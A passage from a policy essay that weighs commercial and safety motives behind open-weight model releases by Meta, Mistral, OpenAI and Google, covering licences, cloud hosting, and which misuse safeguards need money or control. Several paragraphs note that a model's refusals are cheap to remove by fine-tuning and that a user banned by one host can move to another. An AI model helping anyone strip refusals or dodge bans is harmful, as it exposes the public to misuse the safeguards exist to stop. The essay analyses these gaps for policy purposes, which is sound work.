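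Meta benefits less directly from its open models. Patience calls them a distribution strategy for hardware that Meta does not control. Muse Spark Open fits that description, since Meta optimised it for Apple's computers, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's closed AI, and compared such dependence to the limits Apple had placed on Meta's phone apps.

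Meta also has political reasons to release open models. It released Muse Glimmer, its smaller open model, with an essay by Zuckerberg. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised American restrictions that he said benefit foreign labs. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) names the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek as the rivals he had in mind. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. Meta might publish a model to compete for those users even if it earned nothing from the release.

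### Licences that protect hosting

The licences are the clearest sign of commercial interest. Meta and Mistral both restrict who may sell access to their largest open models. IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral releases some other models under its non-production licence, which requires any commercial supplier, regardless of revenue, to get a separate licence.

As reported, these clauses depend on whether a host sells access and, in Meta's case, on how much it earns, rather than on what it does about misuse. This suggests that they are not mainly safety measures. Meta requires large hosts to get permission to serve Muse Spark Open even if they have excellent filters, but lets small hosts serve it without an agreement even if they have none.

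OpenAI and Google don't ask for such an agreement. Their open models are much weaker than the ones they sell, so a rival that hosts the open models is unlikely to take many customers from GPT or Gemini.

### Safety reasons beside commercial ones

Meta gave a safety reason for holding back weights before it had a closed model to sell. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its closed model, Muse Spark, nine months later. PYMNTS had reported in spring 2025 that Meta was considering paid subscriptions for its assistant, so Meta may already have had sales in mind. The timing is consistent with real caution, commercial planning, or both.

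Zuckerberg put more weight on the opposite danger in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His argument is roughly this:

1. If only one person, company or government had superintelligence, it could overpower everyone else.
2. If everyone has it, people and institutions can keep one another in check.
3. Those who defend against criminals will have more computing power than the criminals, and sometimes better models.
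4. Spreading the technology widely is therefore safer than restricting what people can do with it.

The third step is the most doubtful. More computing power helps a defender find a flaw in software, but someone still has to install the fix. The step is even weaker for biology, where a defence may require a new vaccine. Zuckerberg calls for humility about biological and chemical risks because there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. But the difficulty of the work may also have stopped them, and a capable model could make it easier. In April, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for such weapons before safeguards were applied.

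Even if the argument is right, it does not require Meta to publish weights. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which others pay for more computing power. Meta can provide both from its own servers, with filters and monitoring. A free hosted assistant lets many people use a model but leaves control with Meta, which fits poorly with an essay about the balance of power. Open weights would answer that objection better, but Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would resume releasing the weights of "some" models, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

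Two months later Meta kept its Wonder models closed. Zuckerberg has also suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, TechCentral.ie reports, so Meta is now doing what he warned about. Alexandr Wang's stated reasons don't show whether the motive was safety or business. The Wonder models are Meta's most capable, so they have the most potential for harm and are also the ones customers are most likely to pay for. Telling the two motives apart would require seeing whether Meta released a model that was dangerous but unprofitable, or harmless but profitable.

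Meta has promised an independent board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board could limit the influence of commercial pressure on release decisions if its members see the test results before the weights are released. It is unconfirmed whether the board reviewed Muse Spark Open.

### When a cloud company hosts the weights

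When a company such as Amazon or Microsoft hosts another developer's open-weight model, it can see the requests, but the developer may earn nothing from them. If safeguards depended only on access to requests, all those lost in an open-weight release should return when a host runs the model.

Many companies that host open-weight models can ban customers, but each host sees only its own customers. Someone banned by one provider of gpt-oss can go to another unless the hosts share information about bans, and OpenAI may never learn of the ban.

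How much control there is also depends on the kind of hosting. In serverless hosting, the host runs the model and the customer only sends requests. With managed compute, the customer rents the machines that run the model, which is closer to having a private copy. Microsoft offers both, according to IntuitionLabs. Muse Spark Open is available through Amazon's SageMaker, where customers typically run models on machines they rent.

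The terms of Amazon and Microsoft, as IntuitionLabs describes them, deal mainly with permission:

- On Bedrock, Amazon's serverless service, models from other companies may come with additional terms or the seller's own licence agreement. Models that Amazon offers through its Marketplace reach the customer under a separate agreement.
- On Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service, customers accept the model's licence terms when they choose a serverless deployment.

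These terms set out the rules customers have agreed to, but not whether anyone checks for compliance. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon and Microsoft filter or monitor requests to open-weight models by default.

The rules depend on the developer's licence. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud and many others as hosts of its older Llama models, which remain subject to Meta's licence and acceptable use policy. Those hosts' customers therefore have to follow Meta's rules, but only the host can see a violation. The Apache licence for gpt-oss has no list of forbidden uses, so any such list has to come from the host. When people run the weights of Medium 3.5 themselves, Mistral can enforce its usage rules only by contract, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*.

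The host has to pay for filtering or pass the cost on to its customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter costs five cents per million tokens and a host charges 50 cents per million. The filter would use up a tenth of the host's price. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same filter would use up only 0.125% of its price. Hosts of the same open weights sell nearly the same product and compete largely on price, so each is reluctant to add a cost that its rivals avoid.

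Customers may also prefer less monitoring. Mozilla says closed providers offer zero data retention as standard, meaning they do not keep customers' requests, while open models often lack it. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but a provider that keeps nothing will find it hard to notice a dangerous task split across requests over a week. Income can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as pay for it. Meta's discount for Contributor instead encourages data retention, since customers pay less if they let Meta keep and use their data. It is unconfirmed whether Meta also searches that data for misuse.

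Responsibility is divided in much the same way, with the developer responsible for the model it released, customers for how they use it, and the host for its own service. In the EU, a host that serves the weights unchanged normally does not take on the developer's duties. If a host leaves safety controls to its customers and a customer misuses the model, no one monitoring its use has a reason to stop the misuse.

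Access through a hosting provider makes the safeguards possible again, but someone must also be willing to pay for them. Sending the same harmful requests to gpt-oss through all fifteen providers and through a private copy would show how much that willingness matters. If every provider blocked far more requests than the private copy did, access would explain most of the difference. If only the expensive providers did, money would matter too.

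### What each safeguard needs

The table sorts safeguards by what a company needs to use them. "Continuing income" means the safeguard costs money for as long as people use the model.

| Safeguard | Control of the service | Continuing income | One-off spending before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitoring across conversations | yes | yes | yes |
| Identity checks and vetted access | yes | yes | little |
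| Repairing the model for all users | yes | yes | no |
| Withdrawing the model | yes | no | no |
| Hosted preview before an open release | yes, for a few weeks | no | little |
| Worst-case testing, such as malicious fine-tuning | no | no | yes |
| Refusal training | no | no | yes |
| Filtering the training data | no | no | yes |
| Licence terms against harmful use | no | only to enforce them | no |
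| A fixed limit on how dangerous an open model may be | no | no | no |
| Publishing the test results | no | no | no |
| Keeping the weights private | no | no | no |

Most safeguards that need continuing income also require the developer to control the service, so they are lost on downloaded copies of a model even if the developer is rich. Withdrawing a model also requires control but takes hardly any money. It can reduce sales, though, which gives the company a reason to delay.

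A developer can do refusal training, data filtering and worst-case testing before it decides how to release a model, and none of the three requires hosting the model or having a steady income. They are the fairest basis for comparing the four companies, because open release does not prevent a company from doing any of them.

Setting a fixed limit, publishing results and keeping the weights private cost almost no money, though a company that withholds a model gives up the benefits of releasing it. If they have done the tests, Google could publish a severe-risk rating for Gemma 4, and Meta one for Muse Spark Open, for roughly the cost of writing it down. A company might keep detailed results private to avoid helping attackers, or to avoid criticism and legal trouble. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to leave out dangerous details, but it does not apply to the overall rating.

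Zuckerberg has proposed another measure that does not require a hosting business. He wants leading developers to give the government new models while they are still in training, so that officials can look for dangers and repair important systems early. This would be especially useful before an open release, because defenders would have the model for longer before the public gets it. Whether Meta did this with Muse Spark Open is unconfirmed.

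### Who pays for worst-case testing

OpenAI's hosted business supplied two things for the tests of gpt-oss that a small developer could not easily copy: the training software and a model, o3, to compare the results with.

This makes a profitable closed line useful but not essential. Removing a model's refusals and retraining it on a small scale are cheap, though good training material and expert testers cost more. A developer can do a limited version of the test, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, and report which attacks it left out.

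Lack of money is an especially poor explanation in Mistral's case. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026, news.at reports. If a thorough fine-tuning test cost €5 million, which is a guess, that would be less than 0.2% of the money raised. Google and Meta have far more to spend. Whether a company does the test seems to depend more on its rules and priorities than on its budget.

Selling closed models may also affect how a company reacts to safety test results. OpenAI earned no licence fees from gpt-oss, so it would have lost little direct income by cancelling the release. But a company that sells closed models can benefit if its tests make open weights look dangerous, because customers may then stay with the paid product. Outside reviewers can help with both problems if they see the data and can freely publish their findings.

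A company that can host a model does not have to abandon it if it fails the test. OpenAI could have put gpt-oss behind its filters and sold access to it, and Mistral and Meta had the same option with Large 4 and Muse Spark. A developer that only publishes weights would have to abandon the model, weaken it or accept the risk.
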